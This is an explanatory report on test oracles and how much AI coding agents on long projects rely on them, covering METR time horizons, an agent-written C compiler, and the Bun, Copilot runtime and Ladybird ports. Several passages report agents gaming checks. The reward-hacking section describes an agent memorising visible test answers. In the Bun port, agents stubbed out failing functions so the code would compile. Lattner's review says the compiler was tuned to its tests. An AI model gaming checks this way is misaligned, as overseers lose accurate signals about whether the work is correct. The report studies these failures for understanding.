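# AI agents on long tasks, with and without an oracle to test against

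## What is a test oracle, and what kinds are there?

A test oracle is anything that can distinguish a correct output from an incorrect one, such as a list of known answers, an older program that already does the job, a proof checker, or a qualified person. The term comes from software testing, and *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a 2015 survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces it to William Howden's work in 1978. Oracles have become important in AI because agents now finish software projects that would take a skilled person weeks or months, and in many of the best-known cases the agents had an oracle to check their work against. How much their success depends on the oracle affects how well we can expect agents to do at work that lacks one, including AI safety research.

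An AI agent consists of a language model, which only produces text, and a scaffold. The scaffold is software that turns some of that text into actions, such as running a command or editing a file, and returns the results so that the model can choose the next step. A long-horizon task is one that would take a skilled person days, weeks or longer. Many short tasks do not add up to a long-horizon task. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page kept by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gives the example of a thousand one-hour maths problems, which amount to a one-hour task done a thousand times because many people could share them out. Debugging a complex system is different because each fix uncovers a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what came before.

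METR also supplied the usual measure of how long a task an agent can manage. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, defined the 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that an agent completes half the time. They timed skilled people on a set of tasks, ran each agent on the same tasks about eight times, and fitted a curve:

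P(success) = σ(β · (log h − log t))

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the agent's time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability and equals one half at zero, so the agent has an even chance of success when t equals h. In 2025 OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes. METR released its newest measurements on 20 November 2026 in the post *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra now finish tasks that take a person about one work week, and that length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

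A time horizon measures the difficulty of a task, and agents usually take much less time than people on the tasks they complete. It also depends on the success rate: Kwa and colleagues found that horizons for 80% success were four to six times shorter. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found the jump from 3 to 30 minutes much easier than the jump from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The main limitation for this report is that METR designed the tasks in its standard suite so that a program could score them. The horizons from that suite therefore describe work that has an oracle, at least for the examiner, and METR reports that agents do substantially worse when graders judge the work as a whole.

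### The oracle problem

A computer can easily generate millions of inputs and run a program on them, but a person or another program must still determine what the correct outputs are. This is trivial for a program that squares a number, because the tester can multiply the input by itself and compare. For a compiler or a tax calculation, it is most of the work of testing. In *Differential Testing for Software*, McKeeman (1998) called evaluating a test's result the "ugliest problem in testing". An automatic harness can confirm that today's result matches yesterday's, but that is useful only if yesterday's result was right. In the hardest cases, people write a program precisely because they do not know the answer.

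Barr and colleagues formally define an oracle D as a partial function that takes a record of a system's inputs and outputs and returns true or false, or, for some records, nothing. They compare D with the ground truth G, an imaginary oracle that is always right. D is sound if D(a) implies G(a), meaning that everything it accepts is correct. D is complete if G(a) implies D(a), meaning that it accepts everything correct. In general, an oracle cannot be both. For instance, a check that rejects only crashes rarely rejects a correct answer, but it accepts any wrong answer the program produces without crashing.

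### What each kind needs beforehand

The simplest oracle is a list of inputs with their expected outputs. Someone must know the right outputs in advance, and the list covers only the inputs that person thought of. Many test suites work this way.

With a reference implementation, meaning an existing program whose behaviour defines what the new one should do, the tester does not have to write down the expected answers. In differential testing, the tester gives both programs the same input and treats any difference in output as a sign of a fault. McKeeman's group at the computer maker DIGITAL tested C compilers this way, using randomly generated C programs as the input. Random characters soon stopped being productive because a compiler rejects them before most of its code has run, so the group built test programs at seven levels of quality. At the top level, the programs compiled, ran and printed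 enough for a difference to show. When two compilers disagreed, another tool shortened the test program, typically from 500 or 600 lines to a few, which could take 10,000 compilations or more. The method exposed new bugs every day, but a mismatch does not show which program is wrong, and most of the bugs were in the compilers that DIGITAL was using for comparison.

Two compilers can also disagree when both are correct, because the C standard leaves some choices to the compiler. *C4* (Windsor, Donaldson and Wickerson, 2021) deals with a harder case, testing how compilers handle programs whose parts run at the same time. Such a program can have several valid final states, so results from two compilers may differ by chance. For small programs, *C4* computes every outcome the language allows and flags a possible bug only when a real run produces an outcome outside that set.

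An older version of the same program can also serve as the reference, as Barr and colleagues describe, if the change was a repair. It cannot check a new feature, and it is wrong where the requirements have changed. If no reference exists, a second team can write the program independently, and the tester can compare the outputs of the two versions. Their agreement is weaker evidence of correctness when the teams' errors are not independent, since both teams can misread the same requirement in the same way.

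With a fixed-point oracle, the tester applies a system to itself and requires that the result stay the same, so the test needs neither known answers nor a reference. Monperrus (2026), in *TinyMonOS*, used one on a compiler that an AI agent had written. The compiler translated its own source code, the resulting compiler translated it again, and the two results had to match byte for byte. But few programs can process themselves, and a compiler that reproduces itself can still mistranslate a construct that its own source never uses.

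A tester who doesn't know the right answer may still know how several answers must relate. For example, a program's results for e^0.3 and e^−0.3 must multiply to 1, whatever their values. Testers call a rule that links different runs of one program a metamorphic relation. A non-arithmetical example is that a web search for "A or B" should not return fewer pages than a search for A alone. Barr and colleagues regard automating the discovery of these relations as the method's biggest challenge. The weakest property, that a program should not crash, requires no knowledge of what the program is for and applies to almost any program.

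A proof checker can check cases that no number of test runs can, because a valid proof holds for every input its statement covers. The checker needs a formal statement of what the program must do and a proof in a language it can process. The proof can come from an unreliable author, because the checker verifies each step. The formal statement is the weak point, because often none exists, and an existing one can leave out behaviour that matters.

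Some tasks are graded with a numerical score instead of against a right answer. One task used by Kwa and colleagues is to make a program that tests trading strategies on past data run 30 times faster while preserving all of its functions. If the evaluator wants a pass or a fail, the score also needs a threshold, which Kwa and colleagues set at human performance. In the trading example, a clock can measure the speed-up, but checking that the program kept all of its functions requires a separate oracle.

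The remaining kind of oracle is human judgement, which needs a qualified person with time to spare. *A Survey on Test Oracles* (Nardi and Damasceno, 2015) describes human oracles as error-prone, slow and very expensive. In one experiment that Barr and colleagues cite, a tool guessed rules that a set of Java programs seemed to obey, and people then judged whether each rule was correct. They judged half of the incorrect rules to be correct. In another study, people judged test cases faster and more accurately when the inputs resembled readable words.

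### One small program under several oracles

Suppose a date parser reads dates in British order, day first, and returns a day, a month and a year, or an error if the date does not exist. It has three faults. It swaps day and month in numeric dates, so 03/04/2026 becomes 4 March instead of 3 April. It treats every fourth year as a leap year, so it accepts 29/02/1900, although 1900 was not a leap year. It also crashes on an empty line.

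| Oracle | Swapped day and month | Accepts 29/02/1900 | Crash on an empty line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty expected outputs | Caught, unless day and month are equal in all of them | Missed, unless the author listed this date | Missed, unless the author listed this case |
| Comparison with an older parser on generated input | Caught | Caught, if the older parser is right and the date comes up | Caught, if the input includes empty lines |
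| Round trip: print a valid date, then parse it | Missed, if the printing code makes the same swap | Missed | Missed |
| Relation: "3 April 2026" and "03/04/2026" must give the same date | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| Random input, watching only for crashes | Missed | Missed | Caught, if an empty line comes up |
| Proof against a formal specification | Caught, if the specification puts the day first | Caught, if it includes the rule for century years | Caught, if it covers every possible line |
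| Score: share of 10,000 real dates read correctly | Caught | Score hardly moves | Score hardly moves |
| A person reading the results | Caught, if the reader knows that the dates are British | Missed by most readers | Caught |

A date parser cannot parse itself, so the strict fixed-point check does not apply. The closest alternative is a round trip, which prints a date, parses the result and checks that the date is unchanged. But if one author mistakenly put the month first in both the printing and parsing code, the two errors cancel and every test passes. Monperrus found the same pattern in code that wrote and read arrays with the same wrong formula.

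Even comparison with an existing program can mislead. Excel accepts 29 February 1900, an error Microsoft keeps for compatibility with an older spreadsheet, so a tester who used Excel as the reference would mark a correct date parser as faulty. In other cases, the request doesn't specify the right answer. The year in 03/04/68 could be 1968 or 2068, and somebody must decide which is right before a test can check it. A clerk who knows that the column holds pensioners' birth dates would choose 1968.

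### The trainer, the agent and the evaluator

The developer who trains a model, the agent that does the task and the evaluator who grades the result can each use an oracle, and they may use different ones.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, an oracle scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, credits this method with the gains in coding and mathematics, where computers can check solutions. The method is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction.

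An in-loop oracle is one that the agent can consult while it works. For example, the agent can run tests, read the failures, change the code and run the tests again. An evaluator uses a grading oracle after the agent has finished. Visible tests are those the agent can see or run, and held-out tests are those the evaluator keeps back.

An agent might receive only a written description of the date parser, while the evaluator has the old parser and compares the agent's version with it on a million dates. The evaluator then has an excellent oracle, but the agent has only whatever tests it writes for itself. An agent that rewrites a payroll system can compare every payslip with the old program's output, but if the manager also asked for code that new staff can maintain, that part can only be graded by opinion. A model trained on exercises with checkable answers may also go on to do work that has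 none. In one part of its November 2026 update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its own researchers scored the designs. According to Newsroom America, the researchers judged none of them useful.

Saying that a task has "no oracle" is therefore ambiguous unless we specify whether the agent or the evaluator lacks one. When Kwa and colleagues read through failed runs by OpenAI's GPT-4 and o1, they noticed that the agents struggled in settings without clear feedback loops. This observation is about the in-loop oracle, because the evaluators could score all of those tasks automatically. It is also about older models, which much stronger ones have since replaced.

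### Coverage, cost, speed and gaming

Coverage is the share of important behaviour that an oracle can check. Programmers often approximate it by recording which lines of code run during the tests, which McKeeman calls the simplest measure of completeness. This reveals code that no test has run, but the lines that did run can still contain faults. For example, the date parser's leap-year line handles 29/02/2024 correctly and fails only in most century years.

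An oracle's uses depend on how quickly it gives a result and how much money or effort each query takes. McKeeman describes differential testing as using computer time in place of human effort. An agent that changes its code hundreds of times in a day can use a test that finishes in seconds to guide those changes. A panel of experts that reports next week is useful for little beyond grading the finished work. Setting up an oracle also takes effort, and for a proof checker this may be nearly all of the effort, since somebody has to write the formal statement before the first quick check can run. Evaluations can be slow even when scoring is automatic. METR estimates that the roughly 1,000 runs of a time-horizon measurement could in theory finish in about a day, but that the whole process takes one to two weeks or more.

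Part of that time is spent looking for reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure without doing what the measure was meant to capture. For example, an agent with twenty visible tests for the date parser could store the twenty answers and parse nothing. Held-out tests catch that trick, but an oracle that is good enough to catch honest mistakes can still fail against optimisation. Honest mistakes can occur almost anywhere, so a reasonable set of tests will catch many of them, but an agent or a training process that optimises for the score tends towards the specific wrong outputs that the oracle accepts. METR flags suspicious runs with language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and several people review the flagged runs before any score becomes final, so even its automatic oracle is backed by human review.

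## What did the agents that wrote a C compiler have to test against?

In early 2026, 16 AI agents wrote a C compiler in two weeks. They could test it against four kinds of oracle: published compiler tests, existing programs that had their own tests, regression checks, and GCC, the standard C compiler on Linux.

Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, ran the project with Claude Opus 4.6, a model Anthropic had just released. As he reported in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that February, the agents needed nearly 2,000 sessions, cost just under $20,000 and produced about 100,000 lines of Rust code. Their compiler can build version 6.9 of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, for x86, ARM and RISC-V processors. The agents had no internet access.

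A C compiler translates source code into assembly language, a readable form of the processor's instructions. An assembler turns each assembly file into an object file of machine code, and a linker joins the object files into one program. If the compiler mistranslates a line, the program may still run but give a wrong answer. This error, called a miscompilation, is hard to notice without an oracle.

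Each agent ran in an endless loop of sessions. It started each session with no memory of earlier ones, read the project's progress notes, claimed a task by writing a small file to a shared folder, did the work and merged it with the other agents' work. No agent was in charge. Each usually took what Carlini calls the "next most obvious" problem, which for most of the project was a failing test.

### Test suites, real programs and regression checks

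The agents began with compiler test suites, including GCC's "torture tests", a large collection of C programs that GCC's developers use to find faults in their compiler. The project also has its own tests, each a folder containing a C program and its expected output and exit code, according to the project's README (Anthropic's *CCC*). Because the tests were independent, 16 agents could work on 16 different failures. Full runs took too long, so Carlini added a fast option that ran 1% or 10% of the tests. Each agent got the same sample every time, so it could tell when its change had broken something. The samples differed between agents so that together they covered more of the suite.

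Once the pass rate reached 99%, each agent tried to compile a small open-source project, such as the database SQLite or the programming language Lua. Many such projects have extensive tests. According to the README, PostgreSQL, a larger database, passes all 237 of its regression tests when built with the new compiler, and the video software FFmpeg passes 7,331 tests. Developers wrote these tests to find faults in their own code, but the tests can also check a compiler. If PostgreSQL passes when built with GCC but fails when built with the new compiler, the fault is probably in the new compiler.

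Carlini added regression checks near the end of the project, when the agents' new features had begun to break old ones. His pipeline tested each change and enforced stricter rules against breaking working code. Such a pipeline detects only that a result has changed, but the test suites had already confirmed that many of the old results were correct.

The agents could not use the fixed-point check that Monperrus applied to another AI-written compiler, because their C compiler was written in Rust and so could not compile its own source code.

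### How GCC split the kernel into separate problems

The agents at first got stuck on compiling the Linux kernel. Each hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so 16 agents achieved no more than one would have. Their oracle was whether the kernel booted, which gave a single result for thousands of files. A standard x86 configuration has 2,844 C files, according to *CCC vs GCC* (2026), an outside test of the compiler.

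Carlini's solution was to build kernels partly with GCC:

1. The harness picks a random share of the kernel's files for the new compiler. GCC compiles the rest, which is most of the kernel.
2. The linker joins all the object files into one kernel. This is possible because both compilers follow the same conventions for laying out data and passing it between functions.
3. If the kernel works, the harness clears the new compiler's share of the files.
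4. If the kernel fails, the harness gives some of the suspect files back to GCC and builds again, which narrows the search.
5. When few enough files remain, an agent looks for the bug in the new compiler that spoils them.

Suppose a kernel has 1,024 files and the new compiler mistranslates exactly one. The first build compiles 512 files with the new compiler and the rest with GCC. If the kernel fails to boot, the mistranslated file is among the first 512. Otherwise, it is among the rest. Each later build halves the number of files left to check, so the search takes ten builds, because 2^10 = 1,024. Testing the files one at a time could take 1,023 builds. The real kernel has 2,844 files, so twelve builds would be enough to find a single mistranslated file.

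Halving still finds a mistranslated file when there are several, but the share of files that the new compiler handles in the first build matters. Suppose it mistranslates 20 of the 1,024 files. If it compiles a random half of all the files, the chance of avoiding all 20 is about one in a million, so practically every first build fails. If it compiles 5%, about 36% of builds contain no mistranslated file and about 38% contain exactly one. A small share also makes two agents likely to find different bugs, which was the purpose.

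GCC compiled parts of the kernel, which Carlini could presume were correct, and the test was whether the kernel booted. Ordinary differential testing would instead have compared the two compilers' outputs. Without GCC, the agents would have known that something was wrong but not where. A boot runs only part of the kernel, so the test would miss a mistranslated function that the boot never reaches.

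Halving fails when faults interact. For example, the new compiler's version of file A might leave stray data in half of a register (one of the processor's small, fast storage slots), while its version of file B wrongly assumes that this half is empty. If GCC compiles either file, the kernel works. A random split puts A and B in different halves about half the time. Both kernels built partly with GCC then boot, although the one built entirely with the new compiler fails. A search that tested only one half of the files would wrongly place the fault in the other.

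Carlini therefore needed delta debugging, a family of methods for shrinking a failing case, to find pairs of files that failed only together. In the example, the tester first tries the new compiler on each half of the files separately, and both kernels boot. The tester then leaves the first half with the new compiler and repeatedly halves the second, finding B in nine builds. Keeping B with the new compiler, the tester finds A in nine more. The total is 20 builds, compared with 523,776 possible pairs.

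### The human work behind the tests

Carlini wrote none of the compiler, but says that most of his effort went into the agents' environment, meaning the tests and the feedback from them. He found good test suites, wrote the scripts that built and checked the open-source projects, watched for the agents' mistakes and designed new tests to catch them. Because language models can take in only a limited amount of text at once, he had each test run print a few lines and send the details to a log file. Each error appeared there on one line with its cause, so that a simple search would find it.

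Carlini took this trouble because he thought the verifier must be "nearly perfect, otherwise Claude will solve the wrong problem". Apart from the verifier, the agents' only guides to what the compiler should do were a short specification and whatever they had learned about C in training.

InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* quotes a commenter who made a similar point more critically, saying that an engineer still had to redesign tests, build the pipeline when agents broke each other's work, and find a way out when all 16 got stuck on one bug. The GCC harness is the clearest example of this human work. The agents had GCC's example to follow in principle, but Carlini turned it into a tool for locating faults. He does not say how many hours he spent. The $20,000 covers only the use of the model, not his time or the decades of work other people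 put into GCC and the test suites.

The one human-written paragraph in the README advises against using the compiler because nobody has validated its correctness. So the person who built the oracles did not treat passing tests as proof that the compiler was correct. Carlini, who used to look for security holes professionally, warns that when tests pass, people easily assume the job is done, which "is rarely the case".

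### Do the weak points match the missing tests?

For the most part, the compiler is worst where the agents had no oracle, as we would expect if their success came from their oracles. But the agents also failed at some things they could test.

Carlini asked for an optimising compiler and assigned one agent to make its output efficient, but the project's tests record what a program prints and returns, not how long it takes to run. As a result, the compiler's output is slower with all optimisations on than GCC's is with all of them off. Chips and Cheese's *Embracing AI with Claude's C Compiler*, a satirical article with real measurements, reports that performance fell by more than 70% on average across eight standard benchmark programs. One cause is that the compiler keeps copying values to memory and back when it could leave them in registers.

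*CCC vs GCC* reports that 42 database operations took 10.3 seconds with SQLite built by unoptimised GCC and over two hours with SQLite built by the new compiler. One query took nearly all of the two hours, and the other operations together took roughly ten times as long as with GCC. *CCC vs GCC* attributes the slow query to a loop of about a billion steps, each slowed by poor use of registers. But the GCC build answered the same query in 0.047 seconds, which is too short for a billion steps, so it must have used a faster method. The new compiler's build probably failed to use that method because of a fault in the compiled code. Both builds gave the right answer, so the new compiler would pass a test that only compares answers.

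The test format in the README has a place for a working program's expected output but none for an expected error message, so an agent gained nothing from rejecting invalid code. When Chips and Cheese gave both compilers a program that mixed incompatible types, GCC rejected it, while the new compiler produced an executable. Similarly, *Evaluating Claude's C Compiler Against GCC* (2026) found identical results on a range of small programs, down to the last digit of the floating-point arithmetic, but the new compiler left in one of them a message that could never be printed. GCC, with its optimiser on, removed it. No automatic test measured the quality of the Rust code either, although Carlini assigned agents to merge duplicated code and criticise the design. He calls the code reasonable but far below an expert's.

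Tests can block a bad change, but the agents still had to find a good one, and sometimes they failed. An x86 computer starts in an old 16-bit mode, and Linux limits the code for that stage to 32 kilobytes. The agents' version came to more than 60. They could measure how far they were over the limit, and Carlini tried hard to get them under it, but they never succeeded. The compiler calls GCC for that stage instead, which Carlini describes as cheating. Late in the project, the agents also kept breaking old features when they added new ones, even though they had plenty of tests to reveal the damage.

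Results from earlier models also show that an oracle is not enough. Carlini gave the same task to the whole Claude 4 series. The first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler, and Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real project.

The assembler and linker are harder to classify. The agents started on them last, and both were still somewhat buggy when Carlini published, so his demonstration used GCC's. According to the README, the built-in versions now handle all supported processors. When *CCC vs GCC* tried to build the kernel three days after Carlini's post, the new compiler processed all 2,844 C files without an error, but linking failed with about 40,000 errors because some entries in the object files were malformed. That test used GCC only for the 16-bit code and for files already in assembly language, so the new assembler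 may explain why the result differs from Carlini's. Lack of time seems to explain the bugs better than lack of an oracle does, since the agents could have compared their assembler's output with that of an existing one.

The best evidence that missing tests matter is that random testing found bugs in the new compiler that an agent could then fix. John Regehr's research group makes Csmith and YARPGen, two tools that test compilers with randomly generated programs. According to early results on the project's GitHub page, the compiler passed 99% of the torture tests but miscompiled 14 of 101 Csmith programs and 5 of 101 YARPGen programs. Regehr (2026) then ran YARPGen repeatedly, shrank each failing program to a few lines and gave it to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with GCC and another established compiler as references. After 11 fixes, overnight runs of about 200,000 programs from each tool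 produced no miscompilation.

Most of the 11 bugs were basic integer errors, such as treating an unsigned value as signed. Regehr compares them to the mistakes of someone who had not read the C standard carefully. Codex went badly wrong once, when Regehr accidentally gave it a program whose behaviour the C standard does not define. The program had no correct result, and Regehr discarded the fix. This is a small example of Carlini's point about verifiers. Regehr expects more bugs in the parts of C that the two tools do not generate.

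### Lattner's review

The most detailed criticism of the compiler's design comes from Chris Lattner, who started the widely used compiler projects LLVM and Clang. Lattner (2026), in *The Claude C Compiler*, calls it real progress and compares it to what a strong undergraduate team might build early in a project. But he thinks that several design choices suggest the agents were optimising for the tests instead of building general solutions, and gives three examples:

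- The part that generates machine instructions is a "toy", and the optimiser works by rereading assembly text when it should use the compiler's internal representation of the program.
- The parser, which analyses the structure of the source code, recovers poorly from errors and gets some unusual cases wrong.
- The compiler appears not to read the system's header files, which declare the standard functions, and instead has built-in substitutes for whatever its tests needed.

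Lattner considers the last problem the most serious and concludes that the compiler will not generalise well beyond its tests.

The example about headers seems overstated. Within hours of the release, a user reported that the compiler could not build the README's "hello world" program on a fresh installation of Linux. The error messages, reproduced in *CCC vs GCC*, show that the compiler opened the system's main input/output header but could not find two others which that header needed. So the compiler did read system headers, but it looked for some of them in the wrong places. The failure still supports Lattner's broader point, because the compiler depended on details of the machine on which the agents had tested it.

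Regehr's experiment is evidence against the strongest version of Lattner's conclusion, because eleven fixes were enough for the programs that Csmith and YARPGen generate. Regehr says it was a real possibility that the compiler was so specialised for its tests that no small repair would help. The two assessments are compatible, since those programs provide little evidence about headers or error messages. The finished code also makes it difficult to infer why the agents chose a design. A student who had never seen the tests might also write a crude code generator, which is consistent with Lattner's own comparison with undergraduates.

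Lattner leads Modular, which sells compiler technology. He argues in his review that design and judgement become more valuable as AI makes code easier to write, a conclusion that favors his company. His specific criticisms are easier to check, since Anthropic published the source code and its full history.

Lattner also says that the code of GCC and LLVM was clearly in Claude's training data, and that Claude in effect translated large parts of it into Rust. Cutting off the internet did not remove that knowledge. The agents had both excellent oracles and knowledge of how earlier compilers worked, and we can't tell from this project alone how much each contributed.

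## Do other large rewrites and new builds have the same support?

The large rewrites of 2026 had at least as much to test against as the C compiler did. Their agents could read the old program's source code and run its existing tests. Agents that built something new had only partial checks, and their results are rougher or harder to judge.

### Bun: 535,000 lines in 11 days

Bun runs JavaScript outside a web browser, installs packages and runs tests. Its developers wrote it in Zig, where programmers must decide when to free each piece of memory, and mistakes in doing so caused a steady stream of leaks and crashes. In May 2026, Bun moved to Rust, whose compiler rejects many such mistakes. Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, describes the move in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026). At the peak, about 64 instances of Claude worked at once to port 535,496 lines of Zig. Sumner works for Anthropic, which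 bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. At public prices, the work would have cost about $165,000.

The agents had four kinds of check:

- Bun's own test suite. Its developers had written it in TypeScript, so it did not depend on the language Bun itself was in. On Linux it has 60,624 tests, which make nearly 1.4 million individual checks.
- The Zig original. The agents translated it file by file and kept its structure, so a reviewer could read the two versions side by side.
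- The Rust compiler. At one point it reported about 16,000 errors, which the agents divided among themselves and fixed.
- Other instances of Claude. At least two reviewed each change without seeing the reasoning of the agent that wrote it, under instructions to assume that the code was wrong. In one case they found code that would have freed the same memory twice, although it compiled and looked plausible.

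Before any of this, Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide for the other agents. After a trial on three files, the agents translated all 1,448. None of the translated code worked at first. The agents fixed the compiler errors, got individual commands to run, and then worked through the failing tests. Within two days of the first run on Bun's test servers, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23.

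The compiler alone was a poor oracle. When Sumner asked the agents to make everything compile, some replaced functions that had errors with empty stand-ins. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph-long comment to justify it, and the problem stopped within hours. For most of the 11 days he watched the agents' output, and when something went wrong he changed their instructions instead of fixing the code by hand. He also read a lot of the Rust alongside the Zig and, before merging it, made sure the tests were actually running.

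By July, the Bun team knew of 19 faults the rewrite had introduced, and had fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. For example, Zig runs the code inside an assertion (a check that something is true) in every build, but the Rust assertion the agents chose drops that code from release builds. One such assertion also added a file to a list Bun needed, so a feature worked in debug builds but broke for some users. Another fault came from a placeholder value an agent had left in the code. It cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded the new limit. A test suite can easily miss both faults, since one appears only in release builds and the other only in very large projects.

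The old program was also the wrong reference for some of the behaviour Sumner most wanted to change. It leaked about 3 megabytes each time it bundled a certain test project, so a faithful copy would have leaked too. The team found the remaining leaks with a tool that tracks memory, and after 2,000 builds the new version used 609 megabytes, compared with 6,745 for the old one. Another test passed only if a file with 25,000 nested tables caused an error. The Rust parser failed it because it needed less memory for each level and could read the file successfully.

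Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has run on the Rust version of Bun since 17 June, and Sumner says "barely anyone noticed". The developer Simon Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files in his copy of Claude Code, which confirms that it used the new version. Claude Code's use of Bun is weaker evidence that Bun is correct, because Claude Code is one program and needs only some of Bun's features. The stable release, Bun 1.4, followed later that summer.

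### GitHub's Copilot runtime: one component at a time

The Copilot runtime, the scaffold behind GitHub's coding assistant, manages sessions, tools and calls to the model. GitHub's engineers ported it from TypeScript to more than 800,000 lines of Rust, largely with Copilot itself (Toub, 2026, *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*). The port took about 14.5 weeks, according to *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026).

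The main oracle was an existing set of end-to-end tests, which run the whole program as a user would. The team ran them against the new code throughout (Downie, 2026, *Making the migration affordable*). The old runtime also served as a specification. But *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) warns that agents miss hidden behaviour in an old system. Bun's assertion fault fits that description, since nothing in the old code showed that the assertion did necessary work.

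Sumner had replaced all of Bun at once, because a gradual port needs temporary code to connect the two languages. GitHub's engineers accepted the need for that code and replaced one component per pull request (a proposed change to the code), shipping 135 releases along the way. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that the work took 128 pull requests and that an interface called N-API let the TypeScript and Rust parts work together. The tests therefore ran on a mixture of old and new code, much like the kernels that Carlini built mostly with GCC. If a test began to fail after a change, the new component was the likely cause. Each release also gave users a little more of the new code.

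Toub drove most of the port, and Engineer's Codex gives his own time as roughly three weeks. His colleagues built the connections to other programming languages, worked on the build system and reviewed changes, though headlines credited the port to one engineer and about $120,000 of AI use. Downie reports that one part of the port used 15 agent sessions, each on its own branch of the code. No human read all 800,000 lines, as Jovanović points out, so the only evidence that some of the code is correct is that tests passed and that other agents or users found nothing wrong.

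GitHub could also compare the Rust runtime's speed with the old runtime's. In its benchmarks, the Rust runtime was 3 to 6 times faster when it ran as a separate program and 6 to 21 times faster when it ran inside another program, a mode that was still optional in October. The agents that wrote the C compiler had no comparable speed test.

### Ports and reconstructions with exact answers

Some projects could compare more than the final output. In *Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI* (Willison, 2026), Andreas Kling describes moving part of the Ladybird browser's JavaScript engine from C++ to Rust with Claude Code and Codex. The engine first turns a program into a tree that represents its structure, then into bytecode, a list of simple instructions. Kling's team checked that the old and new versions produced identical trees and bytecode, and reported no regressions. Checking both helps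 to locate a fault, because if the trees match but the bytecode differs, the fault lies in the second step. Kling also had test262, the standard conformance suite for JavaScript. He directed the agents and decided what to port.

In *Grit*, Scott Chacon reports that agents ported Git, the version-control system most programmers use, to Rust. He got the idea from Carlini's compiler, and the port passes Git's entire test suite.

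A shared test suite can also replace a single reference program. Emil Stenström used coding agents to build JustHTML, a parser that turns a web page's HTML into a tree. The HTML standard defines the correct tree even for badly malformed pages, so a test can check for an exact result. The agents worked against the roughly 9,200 html5lib tests, which developers of other parsers had already written. These tests cover correctness in great detail, but they do not measure speed or ease of use.

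In 2026, hobbyists also used AI to reconstruct the source code of commercial video games. The work suits agents because they can automatically check the result against the original, according to TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* (2026). In the strictest check, the agent compiles its code with the compiler the game's developers used and compares the output with the original byte for byte. An exact match guarantees the same behaviour on the same machine, including the original bugs, which makes it stronger evidence than any finite set of tests. A match does not show that a person can read the code, and the original names and comments are usually gone.

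### New software has only part of an oracle

Paul Dix, a database developer whom Willison quotes, thinks people undersell the Bun rewrite when they object that the agents "had an oracle". He thinks AI can produce very complex software for anyone who can "build a verification system and give proper direction". For Bun, most of that system existed before the port began. Developers of a new product have to build their own, and some of their questions have no answer to test against. Engineer's Codex gives the examples of how an interface should feel and whether a function needs to exist.

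The best-known attempt at something closer to a new build is a web browser that agents wrote in January 2026 for Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor. Monperrus says hundreds of agents wrote it in a week. Outside developers who downloaded the code in the first days could not compile it. After Cursor repaired the build, some of them got it running. It displayed readable pages with obvious layout errors, which was enough for a demonstration but not for everyday use.

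The experiment is an imperfect example of work without an oracle. Browsers have published standards and large public test suites, and anyone can open the same page in Chrome and compare. But the agents lacked an old version of their own program with tests that fitted it. Comparing screenshots is also less exact than comparing bytecode, because two correct browsers can draw the same page slightly differently. The agents used early-2026 models, so the contrast with Bun partly reflects several months of model progress.

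Monperrus's TinyMonOS is much smaller but better documented. He gave one agent, running Claude Sonnet 5, an empty repository and a goal. It wrote a simple operating system in 35 minutes, then spent 6.2 hours on the tools that build it, including the compiler that reproduced itself byte for byte. Monperrus set the goals, answered a few questions and wrote no code, and the agent wrote its own tests. He later had ten other agents search the full record of the session for faults, and a script checked the quotations they gave as evidence. They found 113 system faults that the agent had discovered and fixed, 45 of which had produced no error message.

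The record also shows which faults automatic checks exposed. In the C compiler, build errors and tests exposed 40 of the 57 faults, and the agent found the other 17 by reading code. The system also included a game, which Monperrus wanted to have a "good looking GUI like Pokemon Ruby". Automatic tests exposed one of the eight faults in the game and its graphics, while screenshots revealed four, manual runs two and code reading one. Eight faults are too few for a precise rate, and the list leaves out faults that nobody noticed. But the difference is what we would expect, because a battle scene's appearance isn't right or wrong in the way a compiler's output is.

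A new product has a reference to test against once it has a working version. *Lessons from building Copilot Cowork* (Jaloza, 2026) describes how a Microsoft team moved the runtime of Copilot Cowork, its AI agent for office work, from Python to Rust while the product was live. The first version of a product may therefore need much more human judgement than later rewrites.

| Project | Oracle and who made it | Coverage | Human role | Result | Known faults and limits |
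|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bun | Bun team's tests and Zig source; Rust compiler | 60,624 tests on Linux | One engineer designed and supervised the process | In use in Claude Code; stable release in summer 2026 | 19 known regressions by July, all fixed |
| Copilot runtime | GitHub's existing end-to-end tests and old runtime | Behaviour of the whole program | One main engineer; colleagues built connections and reviewed | Over 800,000 lines of Rust in production | No human read all of the code |
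| Ladybird's JavaScript engine (part) | Original C++ version; test262 | Exact trees and bytecode | Kling chose what to port and directed the agents | Output identical to the original | No regressions reported |
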